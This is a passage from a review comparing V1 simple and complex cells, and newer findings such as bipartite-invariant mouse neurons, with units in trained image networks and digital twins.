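Cadena and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, which learned the same ImageNet task as VGG-19 with comparable accuracy. They examined layers with receptive fields of similar size to those in VGG-19 and found far fewer phase-invariant units in ResNet-50's early layers. Each unit's set of preferred images was less diverse on average, and almost no unit's best large texture yielded crops that resembled the images that excited the unit most. Blends of the preferred images still excited the units strongly, which Cadena and colleagues interpreted as tolerance of local deformations. But simple cells also respond well to blends, so some of these units may just be closer to linear filters.

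ResNet-50 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the next few layers and add it to their output. It also differs from VGG-19 in depth and other details, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference. But the comparison shows that training on object recognition isn't enough to produce units like those in VGG-19.

In a more controlled experiment, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) found that even one narrow layer can change which types of unit a network develops. For *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, they trained 2,490 networks and classified the units by their responses to gratings and colours, as a physiologist might. They called a unit spatially opponent if some gratings raised its output above baseline and others lowered it below baseline, and they tested for colour opponency in a similar way.

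In networks whose second layer was a bottleneck, with few channels, almost all the units in that layer were both spatially and colour opponent, while units in the next layer were non-opponent. Networks without a bottleneck had no such difference between layers. These results make it less surprising that VGG-19 and ResNet-50 differ, although the tests did not measure phase invariance.

### Colour and luminance

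Most accounts of complex cells concern black-and-white patterns. Bun and Horwitz (2023), in *Color and luminance processing in V1 complex cells and artificial neural networks*, studied colour tuning in object-recognition networks. They selected units in the second convolutional layer whose responses did not change with the phase of a grating. Some were tuned to luminance (brightness) alone and others to a nonlinear combination of luminance and colour, but very few were tuned to colour alone. A review of published recordings found a similar distribution among V1 complex cells.

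This is a stronger comparison than phase invariance alone, because phase invariance doesn't require any particular colour tuning. A unit that squared and added the outputs of two filters that respond only to colour would be just as phase-invariant. Bun and Horwitz speculated that the shared pattern helps with object recognition. Lighting can change which side of an object's boundary is brighter, and a unit that ignores polarity still detects the boundary. They suggested that a phase-invariant unit that responded only to colour would duplicate information available from other units.

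The match may not be specific to complex cells, though. *The spatial transformation of color in the primary visual cortex* (2001) reports a similar pattern among macaque V1 neurons in general. Many responded strongly to both colour and luminance, some preferred luminance, and only a few preferred colour. If this mix is typical of V1, complex cells would be expected to share it. The network result also covers only units selected for phase invariance, so it does not show how common such units are.

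### Comparing whole populations

Almost any network can look like cortex if one picks the right few units, so a fairer test is to measure many units and compare the distributions of their properties with those in the brain. An early example, *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016), compared units with neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a much later visual area than the one where simple and complex cells were first described. The two populations had similar distributions of size tuning but quite different distributions of stimulus selectivity.

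In 2021, researchers applied the approach to V1 on a large scale, using 13 trained networks. They treated various layers of each network as a candidate V1 and assumed that the input image covered between 4 and 10 degrees of visual angle, which gave 736 candidates. They showed the units textures, noise, and gratings that varied in phase, orientation, stripe spacing and size. They then measured 22 properties for which macaque data had been published, including orientation selectivity, preferred spatial frequency, surround suppression and the F1/F0 ratio.

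For each property, the score was

$$S=\frac{1-D_{\text{model}}}{1-D_{\text{bio}}}$$

$D_{\text{model}}$ is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the units and the neurons, divided by the largest gap possible. $D_{\text{bio}}$ is the gap expected between two samples of real neurons, estimated by resampling the recorded cells. A score of 1 means the network's distribution matches the published one about as well as a repeat of the experiment would.

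For each of the 22 properties, at least one candidate scored above 0.9, but no candidate did well on all of them. The best combined score was 0.81. Higher scores on some properties tended to go with lower scores on others. For example, candidates that matched V1 cells' preferred grating size tended to do worse on one measure of how cells respond to textures.

A classical model, built from Gabor filters with simple-cell and complex-cell stages and parameters set from V1 data, scored 0.90, matching V1 tuning better than the best trained networks did. The comparison somewhat favors the classical model, because physiologists designed such models around measurements of this kind. The result also depended on the model's details, as another version scored only 0.70.

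In *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023) used the same 22 properties to score a ResNet-50 trained on small images. The network's first group of layers scored 0.805 overall, with 0.89 for orientation tuning and 0.68 for response selectivity. Adding several cortex-like components raised the overall score to as much as 0.858. Yet Cadena and colleagues found almost no phase-invariant units in the first group of layers of the same architecture.

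The two results are compatible, even apart from the networks' separate training. The F1/F0 ratio is only one of 22 properties, so a network could have the wrong mix of simple and complex cells and still score well overall. A low F1/F0 ratio is also easier to achieve than a high shift invariance index. Most of the 22 scores compare one property at a time, so they would not show whether the right properties occur together in the same units.

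The mix of cell types can also vary greatly with the learning method. Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Response of the SFA units with respect to phase and orientation*, measured units trained by slow feature analysis, which finds features that change slowly as images change over time. In one simulation, 45 of 50 units (90 per cent) had an F1/F0 ratio below 1 and so would count as complex, compared with 39 per cent of cells in De Valois and colleagues' macaque sample. Dähne and colleagues cautioned against expecting the simulation to reproduce the proportions in cortex.

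### Digital twins and vision transformers

Even training a network on recordings from neurons does not determine how its individual units behave. A digital twin is a network fitted to recorded neurons to predict their responses to new images. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight twins on V1 recordings from freely moving mice. All eight had the same data, training objective and recurrent stage, which combines information across video frames. They differed in the visual encoder, which processes each frame. The researchers tested the encoder's output units with gratings.

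The units had broadly mouse-like orientation selectivity and preferred spatial frequencies, but the distributions of their properties, including F1/F0, varied between encoders. Two of the twins had almost identical prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533. Lima and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of eight orientations was shown from the encoder's output, and it was right 78 per cent of the time for one twin and 61 per cent for the other. Predicting V1 responses therefore does not require hidden units with one particular set of tuning properties.

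Vision transformers are a harder test of whether V1-like tuning emerges by itself, because they can combine information from the whole image even in their first layer. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, showed gratings to models trained in several ways, including supervised classification and self-supervised methods. Many units were selective for orientation, with tuning widths of 15 to 40 degrees, which they consider V1-like. In most models, the representation of orientation was strongest in the early or middle layers and then weakened. Training method mattered more than model size. Training a network to fill in hidden parts of an image produced a representation of orientation that was still strengthening at the last layer.

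These results don't show whether any of the units are complex cells. Mohan and colleagues presented each grating at four phases, 90 degrees apart, and combined the responses as

$$\bar r=\sqrt{\tfrac14\sum_{\varphi} r(\varphi)^2}$$

The calculation gives a value of 0.71 both for a linear unit whose response follows $\cos\varphi$ and for a unit that responds at 0.71 for every phase, so it can't distinguish a phase-selective unit from a phase-invariant one. The study also averaged each response over all the patches of the image before this step, which hides how a unit behaves at a single position. The study is good evidence for orientation tuning in transformers, but phase invariance needs a test that keeps the phases and positions separate.

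### Time and surroundings

Most of these experiments leave out time. A standard image network turns a still image into a fixed set of numbers, so it processes a drifting grating as separate pictures. The test can show that a unit responds equally to every phase, but not whether it prefers one direction of motion, responds more strongly when a stimulus first appears, or adapts to a pattern that stays on the screen. Lima and colleagues' twins combine information across frames, but the phase test used still gratings and measured units before the recurrent stage.

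In V1, a pattern outside a cell's receptive field can suppress its response to a pattern inside, probably through connections from neighbouring cells and feedback from later areas. In a purely feedforward network, pixels outside a fixed region of the image cannot affect a unit's response. Large gratings can still suppress the response within that region, and the 2021 comparison found such suppression in networks with no lateral or feedback connections. But the size of the suppressive surround often did not match V1. The median score across all 736 candidates was 0.41 for the surround's diameter, compared with 0.96 for preferred orientation.

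Adding a biologically plausible mechanism to a network doesn't necessarily make its units respond more like cortical cells. When Pogoncheff and colleagues gave ResNet-50 filters with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, its score for surround modulation fell from 0.82 to 0.77. Two forms of normalisation raised the score to 0.85 and 0.86.

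## How well the textbook cell types describe real neurons

The simple and complex categories describe real neurons only approximately, though tests of network units usually treat them as a fixed standard. Gabor functions fit most simple cells well, but physiologists disagree about whether complex cells form a separate class. Some V1 neurons also seem to prefer patterns that neither category covers.

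### Simple cells as Gabor functions

Dennis Gabor introduced the function in 1946 to analyse signals in time. No filter can be arbitrarily precise about both where a pattern is and how far apart its stripes are. If $\Delta x$ is the filter's spread in space and $\Delta f$ its spread in spatial frequency, then

$$\Delta x\,\Delta f \ge \frac{1}{4\pi}$$

A quadrature pair of Gabor functions, treated as one complex-valued function, reaches this limit. Marčelja proposed in 1980 that simple cells have receptive fields shaped like Gabor functions, and Daugman extended the idea to two dimensions. In 1987 Jones and Palmer fitted two-dimensional Gabor functions to the receptive fields of simple cells in cats. The remaining error had no spatial structure and looked like noise.

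The fits are also good in macaques. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, showed monkeys a rapid sequence of random gratings and reconstructed each cell's filter from the gratings that preceded its spikes. To compare the shapes of 70 simple cells, Ringach expressed the width and length of each Gaussian window in stripe periods:

$$n_x=\sigma_x f,\qquad n_y=\sigma_y f$$

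Here $f$ is the spatial frequency of the stripes, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the sizes of the window across and along them. A cell with many stripes lies far from the origin of this plane. Many macaque cells lay close to the origin because their receptive fields were little more than blobs with weak orientation tuning. A Gabor function fits a blob well if its window is narrow compared with its stripes, so a good fit is not evidence that a cell detects edges.

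The median distance from the origin for Ringach's cells was 0.43. The round Gabor filter described earlier lies at 0.55, so by this measure it is stripier than at least half of them. Two theories of how V1 might learn its filters, sparse coding and independent component analysis, also predicted too many stripes and too few blobs.

The phases of Ringach's cells clustered around 0 and 90 degrees (after mirror images and reversals of light and dark were treated as equivalent), whereas earlier studies of cats had found an even spread. A quadrature pair has these phases, but the clusters don't show that such pairs exist, because the two members of a pair should differ only in phase. Ringach's blob-like cells tended to have even symmetry and the sharply tuned cells odd symmetry. Ringach could not say whether the results differed from the cat studies because of the species or because the studies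 measured phase and controlled for eye movements differently.

Derivatives of a Gaussian also describe simple cells well, so the success of Gabor fits is weak evidence for which formula, if either, the cortex follows. *Orientation selectivity properties for integrated affine quasi quadrature models of complex cells* (Lindeberg, 2025) models simple cells with these derivatives. The first derivative looks like an edge filter and the second like a bar filter, and adding their squares, suitably weighted, approximates an energy model. *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell* (Hansard and Horaud, 2020) instead combines the first few derivatives at one position to make a response that tolerates small shifts.

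### How a threshold can make two classes

The best-known evidence for two classes is that the distribution of F1/F0 ratios has two peaks. De Valois and colleagues, for example, found clusters near 0.5 and 1.57. In 2002 Mechler and Ringach argued that a single continuous population could produce the same two peaks, because neurons fire only above a threshold.

Suppose a drifting grating makes a neuron's membrane potential (its internal voltage) rise and fall around a mean of $m$ with an amplitude of $a$, both measured from the resting level. The neuron fires in proportion to the amount by which the voltage exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

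$$r(t)=\max(0,\; m+a\cos t-\theta)$$

If the voltage never drops below the threshold, the firing rate is a complete sine wave and F1/F0 is $a/(m-\theta)$, which cannot exceed 1. If it does drop below, the neuron falls silent for part of each cycle, and

$$\frac{F_1}{F_0}=\frac{\phi-\sin\phi\cos\phi}{\sin\phi-\phi\cos\phi},\qquad \cos\phi=\frac{\theta-m}{a}$$

where $\phi$ is half the portion of the cycle, in radians, during which the neuron fires. This ratio lies between 1 and 2. In this simple model, then, the conventional boundary at 1 separates neurons that pause from neurons that don't.

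The table follows a series of neurons whose voltage always peaks at 10 millivolts above rest, with a threshold at 5.

| Mean voltage $m$ | Amplitude $a$ | Voltage ratio $a/m$ | F1/F0 of the spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.50 | 1.65 |

The voltages change in equal steps, but the spike ratio jumps from 0.67 to 1.23 and then stays almost constant. If neurons were spread evenly along this series, few would have ratios near 1 and many would have ratios on either side.

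In 2004, Priebe and colleagues recorded voltages inside neurons in cat V1 to test whether the spike threshold could make a continuous range of cells look like two classes. The ratio used to classify cells as simple or complex had one lopsided peak when calculated from voltages and two peaks when calculated from spikes. Applying a threshold to the voltage distribution reproduced the spike distribution.

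The two classes may still be real. Other neurons receive the spikes, so a threshold might turn a continuum of inputs into two real classes of output, which is how Priebe and colleagues interpret their result. Lian and colleagues also still describe simple and complex cells as distinct classes. But because of the threshold, two peaks in F1/F0 are not enough to establish two kinds of wiring.

More recent evidence for a continuum comes from Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues, in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* (2024). They fitted a very small convolutional network to each of 168 neurons in cats, using responses to natural images. The network applies one filter at many positions, passes each output through an adjustable rectifier, and adds up the results under a Gaussian window. The rectifier is

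$$G(x)=\begin{cases}x & x>0\\ \alpha x & x\le 0\end{cases}\;=\;\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,x+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,|x|$$

When $\alpha=1$, the whole sum is linear and the model describes a simple cell. When $\alpha=0$, the model is a pool of rectified filters, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed, and when $\alpha=-1$, each filter ignores polarity. Two of the example neurons had $\alpha$ values of 0.8 and $-0.12$. In the 29 neurons also tested with gratings, the correlation between $\alpha$ and F1/F0 was 0.84.

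The fitted values of $\alpha$ ran continuously from complex-like to simple-like, and a statistical test found no significant evidence of two peaks in either area 17 (the cat's V1) or area 18. The model has a separate output threshold, so $\alpha$ describes an earlier stage of processing, where values should form a continuum if the threshold argument is right. But the test used only 104 neurons from area 17 and 64 from area 18, and noise in the estimates could hide a real gap between two groups. Complex cells were noisier, with a single trial predicting only 15 per cent of the variance in the average of the other trials, compared with 35 per cent for simple cells.

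### More filters than the energy model

The energy model uses two filters. Researchers can estimate how many filters a real neuron uses with a method called spike-triggered covariance. They show the neuron random patterns, collect those that came just before a spike, and look for directions in pattern space along which the collected patterns vary unusually much or little. If a filter excites the neuron whether its output is positive or negative, patterns that produce strong outputs of either sign will be overrepresented in the collection, which raises the variance along that filter's direction. A suppressive filter lowers the variance along its direction. An energy-model neuron should show raised variance along only two directions.

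Rust and colleagues applied the method to macaque V1 in 2005, using random bars as the stimulus. Both simple and complex cells needed more filters than the one or two in the standard models, and many of the extra filters were suppressive, apparently reducing the response by division. This is evidence against the energy model as a complete account of a cell, but its two filters may still be the most important. Lindeberg points to a 2005 study by Touryan and colleagues in which the two leading filters of complex cells closely matched the first and second derivatives of a Gaussian, which are roughly the edge and bar filters that an energy model would combine.

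A complex cell that pools one filter over a wide range of positions will also show more than two excitatory directions, because two filters cannot reproduce all the shifted copies. Extra filters are therefore not necessarily different kinds of filter. Nguyen and colleagues take advantage of this by learning a single filter and using the Gaussian window to specify where the copies go. Their model has no separate suppressive filters, so it cannot capture the suppression that Rust and colleagues found.

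The number and balance of filters could help explain why phase invariance varies so widely. Lian and colleagues cite several studies of cats in which many complex cells changed their firing substantially with phase.

### What networks fitted to neurons recover

Fitting a network to recordings can reveal a neuron's preferences without assuming a Gabor function in advance. Nguyen and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to the receptive fields their networks had learned, and the median fit left only 7 per cent of the variance unexplained in area 17 and 9 per cent in area 18. Complex-like cells fitted about as well as simple ones. The fits covered only the linear part of each model, so for a complex cell they describe the repeated filter but not the pooling. Some well-fitted cells had round, centre-surround fields, as in Ringach's sample.

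The evidence from mice is less clear. In *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019) trained a separate network for each of 2,455 V1 neurons and synthesised images that maximised the neuron's predicted response. Among the 1,160 neurons whose responses the networks predicted well enough, the median correlation between such an image and its best-fitting Gabor function was 0.77. At that correlation, the Gabor function leaves about 41 per cent of the variation between pixels unexplained.

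Ukita and colleagues repeated the synthesis 100 times per neuron. If the resulting images were shifted copies of one another, they built a complex model that took the largest match between the stimulus and any of the copies. They compared its predictions with those of a simple model that used one image:

$$\text{complexness}=1-\frac{R_{\text{simple}}}{R_{\text{complex}}}$$

where each $R$ is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. By this measure 258 of 997 neurons, or 26 per cent, were complex-like. On simulated cells the method correctly identified 89 per cent of simple cells and 85 per cent of complex ones. If those rates carried over to real neurons, the true share would be nearer 20 per cent. The count also leaves out the neurons with the poorest Gabor fits, so it describes the part of mouse V1 that already resembled the textbook. Changing the selection thresholds moved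 the share between 22 and 36 per cent.

Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, fitted networks to the responses of 355 macaque V1 neurons and synthesised images for several of the best-predicted ones. One neuron preferred a Gabor patch and another a centre-surround pattern. Two others preferred texture-like patterns spread over the whole image, which Kindel and colleagues presented as a new type of V1 response. The evidence for a new type is thin, because nobody showed the synthetic images to the monkeys. The networks predicted these two neurons' responses to unseen photographs with correlations of about 0.9, but the recordings covered only 270 images, and a network trained on so little data may respond to features in a synthetic image that would not affect the neuron.

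### Neurons that prefer complex patterns

In 2018, Tang and colleagues reported stronger evidence for unusual preferences. They imaged neurons in the upper layers of V1 in two awake macaques while the animals viewed up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns. About 1,600 of these were bars and gratings, and the rest were curves, corners, crosses and combinations of shapes. A large proportion of the neurons were highly selective for particular complex patterns.

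With five complex patterns for every simple one, a noisy neuron's best stimulus would often be complex by chance. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021) provided a better test by predicting the responses of 1,413 of these neurons to the patterns. Its networks had fixed first-layer filters, either Gabor filters or more varied shapes learned from natural scenes, including corners and curves. The varied filters predicted responses better, with a larger advantage for neurons that the earlier study had found to prefer complex patterns.

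That is good evidence that a single layer of Gabor filters misses something in these neurons. The neurons could still receive Gabor-like inputs, because a corner detector could combine two edge filters in a way that the shallow networks in this comparison could not reproduce.

In mice, Walker and colleagues (2019) studied neurons' most exciting inputs (MEIs), the images that a digital twin predicts will drive each neuron hardest. Many MEIs did not look like Gabor patches, and some had sharp corners or resembled checkerboards. Unlike Kindel and colleagues, Walker's team then showed the MEIs to the same neurons, which responded more strongly to them than to the Gabor patches chosen for comparison. The unusual shapes were therefore not just artefacts of the twins.

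### Features that suppress a neuron

A neuron's most exciting image doesn't show which images reduce its firing. In 2026, researchers used digital twins of V1 neurons from two macaques to search for the images that excited each neuron most and least, both by screening 1.2 million photographs and by synthesising new images. The most exciting images were conventional, with oriented edges and gratings. For many neurons, the images that excited the same neuron most shared an orientation but differed in position, as expected of complex cells.

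In 281 of 315 neurons with more graded responses, the least exciting images were also significantly more alike than random photographs. These images differed from the neuron's preferred images in orientation, stripe spacing, phase or texture. When the same search was run on simulated cells, a simple cell was least excited by its preferred pattern shifted in phase, and a complex cell had no consistent least exciting pattern. Neither standard model explains the responses of the real neurons' twins.

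Many of these neurons fire at a moderate rate even to a blank screen, so one kind of feature can raise their firing and another can lower it. The researchers describe each neuron as responding along an axis between the two. As a partial check, they recorded each neuron's response to the test photograph that its twin predicted would produce the lowest response, and it was usually below the blank-screen rate. The synthetic images provide weaker evidence because the researchers tested them only on other models. Even when the images have the same overall contrast, their effective contrast may also differ for a nonlinear neuron.

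Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used twins of the same neurons to try to describe their preferred and suppressive features in words. A language model described what each neuron's extreme images had in common, and an image generator drew new pictures from the description. Pictures of preferred features raised the predicted responses of more than 96 per cent of V1 neurons above the 95th percentile of those to photographs. Pictures of suppressive features lowered the predicted responses of only 56 per cent below the 5th percentile, compared with 98 per cent in V4, a later visual area. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppressive features in V1 may be too fine-grained for language to describe.

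### Species and method

The disagreements over Gabor fits partly reflect differences between cats, mice and monkeys, but the studies also measured different things.

| Study | Animals | Signal | Shape examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Anaesthetised cats | Spikes | Linear part of the fitted model |
| Ukita and colleagues | Anaesthetised mice | Calcium | Image with the highest predicted response |
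| Kindel and colleagues | Anaesthetised macaques | Spikes | Images with a chosen predicted response |
| Wu and colleagues | Awake macaques | Calcium | Filters that best predict responses |

The gap between 7 per cent of unexplained variance in cats and 41 per cent in mice therefore does not measure how much the species differ. A linear filter and an optimal image have the same shape only if the neuron is close to linear.

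Comparing studies of the same species helps to isolate the effect of method. Ukita and colleagues described their mouse receptive fields as Gabor-like, whereas Walker and colleagues emphasised how far theirs departed from Gabor functions. The two results differ less than these descriptions suggest. Ukita and colleagues penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels when they synthesised images, which would tend to smooth away sharp corners and checks. They also noted many non-Gabor shapes among the neurons they excluded.

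Macaque studies also differ from one another. The 2026 twins preferred edges and gratings, but Tang and colleagues found many neurons selective for corners and curves. Differences in stimuli and recording depth could each contribute to this disagreement. The twins were trained on neurons' responses to photographs, recorded with electrodes at different depths, while Tang and colleagues used isolated shapes and imaged only the upper layers.

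There is still some reason to think mice and macaques really differ. Walker and colleagues and the 2026 researchers both synthesised images by maximising the response of a digital twin, but only Walker and colleagues, who studied mice, emphasised non-Gabor shapes. The animals saw different images and were recorded with different techniques, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Selectivity for two opposing features is less likely to be specific to one species, because the 2026 researchers found it in both with a similar analysis.

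### Comparing a unit with a continuum

If phase invariance is continuous, "complex cell" names one region of a range, and two units in that region may behave quite differently. Suppose two units have responses that vary as complete sine waves, one with an F1/F0 ratio of 0.2 and the other with a ratio of 0.9. Both count as complex, but the first unit's strongest response is 1.5 times its weakest, and the second's is 19 times its weakest. Reporting where a unit falls in the distribution of V1 cells from a particular species, measured with the same stimuli, is more informative than calling it complex.

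The threshold argument also applies to network units, because a ReLU is a threshold and the bias sets its level. A layer could show two peaks in F1/F0 even if training had produced a smooth range of units. Physiologists need an electrode inside a cell to measure its voltage, but network researchers can read every unit's value before rectification and see whether the two groups are already there.

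Rectification prevents a unit's output from going below zero. A unit whose output is already zero for a blank image will therefore seem to have no suppressive features, even if some patterns push its input far below zero.

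## Curve and texture-boundary detectors in networks and cortex

Researchers who inspect a network's early layers know to look for units like simple and complex cells, because physiologists described those cells long before anyone trained a network on photographs. Two kinds of unit deeper in InceptionV1 help show whether the resemblance extends beyond edge detection. Curve detectors respond to curved lines and outlines, as some neurons in V4 do. High-low frequency detectors respond where a fine pattern meets a coarse one, and they surprised the researchers who found them. Five years later, neuroscientists reported neurons in mouse V1 that seem to respond in a fairly similar way.

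### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen units in the fourth layer of InceptionV1 that respond most strongly to a fine pattern on one side of the receptive field and a coarse pattern on the other. The photographs that activated them most strongly often showed a sharply focused, textured object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the units also responded to changes of texture that didn't mark the edge of an object, such as the line between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, so Schubert and colleagues distinguish them from boundary detectors.

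They tested the fifteen units with synthetic images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, rotating the images and varying the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle.

The detectors get their input from two groups of units in the third layer, one that responds to fine patterns and one that responds to coarse patterns. All fifteen draw on the same two groups, and the orientation of a pattern makes little difference to either group's response. A detector's orientation comes from the arrangement of its weights. On one side of the receptive field the fine group excites it and the coarse group inhibits it, and on the other side these roles are reversed. If $F(x)$ and $C(x)$ are the responses of the fine and coarse groups at position $x$, the detector's response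 is roughly

$$r\approx\max\Bigl(0,\;b+\sum_x a(x)\,\bigl[F(x)-C(x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $b$ is the bias, and the weight $a(x)$ is positive on one side and negative on the other. A single function $a(x)$ works for both groups because their weights are close to mirror images. If one texture fills the whole field, $F-C$ is the same everywhere, and balanced weights on the two sides cancel. If fine texture falls on the positive side and coarse texture on the negative side, both sides raise the response. Swapping the textures makes both contributions negative, and rectification removes the response, so the detector is selective for polarity, like a simple cell. It is in effect an edge filter applied to a map of texture instead of brightness.

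Many units in the next layer respond regardless of that polarity. Schubert and colleagues ranked the fifth layer's units by the overall strength of their connections from the detectors, and eight of the top twenty took part in some form of boundary detection. One of them, which responds to vertical boundaries, has positive weights from detectors with the fine side on the left and from those with it on the right, as well as from units that detect edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines. The complex Gabor circuit, three layers earlier, combines opposite polarities in the same way.

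Schubert and colleagues found units similar to InceptionV1's detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. They also found some candidate detectors in a copy of AlexNet trained to recognise places instead of objects.

### Twenty images for each mouse neuron

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked which changes to an image leave a V1 neuron's response high. They recorded neurons in the upper layers of V1 (layers 2 and 3) while awake mice viewed 5,100 photographs, and trained digital twins to predict the responses of 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. On photographs that the twins had not seen, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 after correction for noise.

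For 10,228 of the neurons, they then synthesised the most exciting input (MEI) and 20 varied images. These images had to differ from one another as much as possible, while each produced a predicted response at least 85 per cent as strong as the MEI's. The method adapts the search that Cadena and colleagues used on VGG-19, but measures the distance between images pixel by pixel.

The next day, Ding and colleagues showed the images to the same animals. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced about 75 per cent of the response to the MEI, a little below the predicted 85 per cent. To test whether the varied images' resemblance to the MEI explained this, they made two sets of control images that were even closer to it. Randomly altered MEIs produced 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, and similar photographs produced 63 per cent. So the neurons tolerate particular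 changes to their preferred image rather than small changes in general. The activity of the whole recorded population still reflected the differences between the varied images, and a simple classifier could use it to tell two of a neuron's varied images apart about 80 per cent of the time.

Ding and colleagues gave each neuron a diversity index, the average distance between its varied images, scaled so that an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The neurons were spread continuously between the two, which fits other evidence that phase invariance is a continuum. For some neurons, all 20 images were nearly identical, as for a simple cell. For a small subset, the images were Gabor patches with different phases, as for a complex cell. Others responded to almost any crop of one texture, as VGG-19's texture detectors do.

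### A fixed pattern beside a shifting texture

Many neurons matched none of these descriptions. Their varied images were nearly constant in one part of the receptive field and changed in the other. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance and describe it with a simple formula:

$$I = m_V\,T + m_F\,I_{\text{MEI}}$$

The masks $m_V$ and $m_F$ divide the receptive field into a variable part and a fixed part. The fixed part shows the same piece of the MEI in every image, while the variable part shows a different crop of a larger texture $T$ each time. The algorithm finds the texture by maximising the average predicted response to its crops. If the variable part fills the receptive field, the formula describes a neuron that tolerates shifts everywhere in the field, as a complex cell does.

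The mice saw images of both kinds. The table gives the neurons' responses as a share of their response to the freely synthesised varied images. The data for the two control sets come from a smaller group of neurons.

| Images shown to the mice | Relative response |
|---|---|
| Fixed part plus shifted texture | 86% |
| Shifted texture throughout | 31% |
| MEI with random changes | 55% |
| Photographs close to the MEI | 63% |

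The fully shiftable images did worse than random changes to the MEI, so the complex-cell description fails badly for these neurons. The bipartite images did well, producing roughly 65 per cent of the response to the MEI, although the varied images are also weaker than the MEI.

Both parts of the MEI contribute to the response. Removing the fixed part reduced the response to 74 per cent, and removing the variable part reduced it to 33 per cent. The content of each part also matters. Replacing the fixed pattern with a random piece of a photograph reduced the response to 55 per cent, and replacing the variable part's texture with another neuron's reduced it to 74 per cent.

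More flexible descriptions did not do better. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, preprint, April 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for two of them. Letting both parts shift, each with its own texture, lowered the predicted response to 69 per cent of that to the bipartite images. Blending a fixed image and a shifting texture over the whole receptive field gave 88 per cent of the predicted response and only 75 per cent of the diversity. The blend tests whether bipartite neurons are just a mixture of simple and complex cells, and the result suggests that the division of the receptive field into two parts is real. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it comes from the twins alone.

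Ding and colleagues chose neurons with relatively high invariance for most of the tests in live animals, so the percentages describe those neurons best. The findings held when they repeated the tests on neurons drawn at random from the reliable and well-predicted ones, which made up about 79 per cent of each recording.

### Where the two parts meet

If the two parts of the receptive field prefer different textures, the neuron might respond best when the edge of an object runs between them. To test this, Ding and colleagues used photographs in which people had outlined each bird. They ran more than a million crops through the twins of 1,200 neurons and compared the 100 crops with the highest predicted responses to 100 random ones. For 51 per cent of neurons, the variable part matched the bird and the fixed part matched the background better in the high-response crops than in the random ones.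 The opposite was true for 5 per cent.

Spatial frequency could explain this alignment, because in about three quarters of the neurons the variable part preferred a finer pattern than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the bird and the background with gratings while keeping the outline between them. Equal numbers of images had a single grating throughout, two gratings that differed in orientation, two that differed in stripe spacing, or two that differed in both. The researchers then found the crop with the highest predicted response for each neuron.

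| Best image | V1 neurons |
|---|---|
| Single grating | 0.9% |
| Boundary in orientation only | 21.6% |
| Boundary in stripe spacing only | 39.2% |
| Boundary in both | 38.3% |

By contrast, 83 per cent of simulated simple cells and 75 per cent of simulated complex cells preferred a single grating. When the gratings differed in spacing, the variable part of a neuron's field tended to line up with the finer grating, whether that grating filled the bird or the background.

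The 99 per cent figure is less striking than it looks, because three of the four image types contained a boundary. Even for a neuron with no preference, the best image would have contained one about three quarters of the time. The test also counts only each neuron's best image, so a boundary that raised the predicted response by 1 per cent counts as much as one that doubled it. With pieces of real photographs, the effect of frequency was consistent in direction but weak. The median correlation between the fineness of the pattern and the predicted response was 0.09 in the variable part and −0.14 in the fixed part. All these results are predictions, because the boundary tests used only the twins.

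Another study gives reason to doubt that mouse V1 detects objects in this way. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that mice could not learn to separate a figure from its background in a way that carried over to new textures. Recordings from V1 and two other visual areas showed no signal that marked the figure regardless of its texture. The two sets of findings are compatible if bipartite neurons detect particular changes of texture rather than objects in general. That would fit the drop in response when Ding and colleagues swapped one neuron's texture for another's. It would also make these neurons more like the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a change of texture whether or not it marks the edge of an object.

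### Could the twin have added the pattern?

A digital twin is itself a convolutional network. If such networks tend to learn texture boundaries whatever their training data, the bipartite structure could come from the twins rather than from the neurons they model. The resemblance to InceptionV1 would then be a resemblance between two convolutional networks.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the twin's design itself produces bipartite fields by running the whole procedure on 60 simulated simple cells and 60 simulated energy-model complex cells. They added realistic noise to the simulated responses and trained networks of the same design to predict them. The searches then recovered Gabor patches with a constant phase for the simple cells and varying phases for the complex cells. For both cell types, the two parts of the field differed only marginally in frequency. The twin's design therefore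 doesn't produce bipartite fields from just any data.

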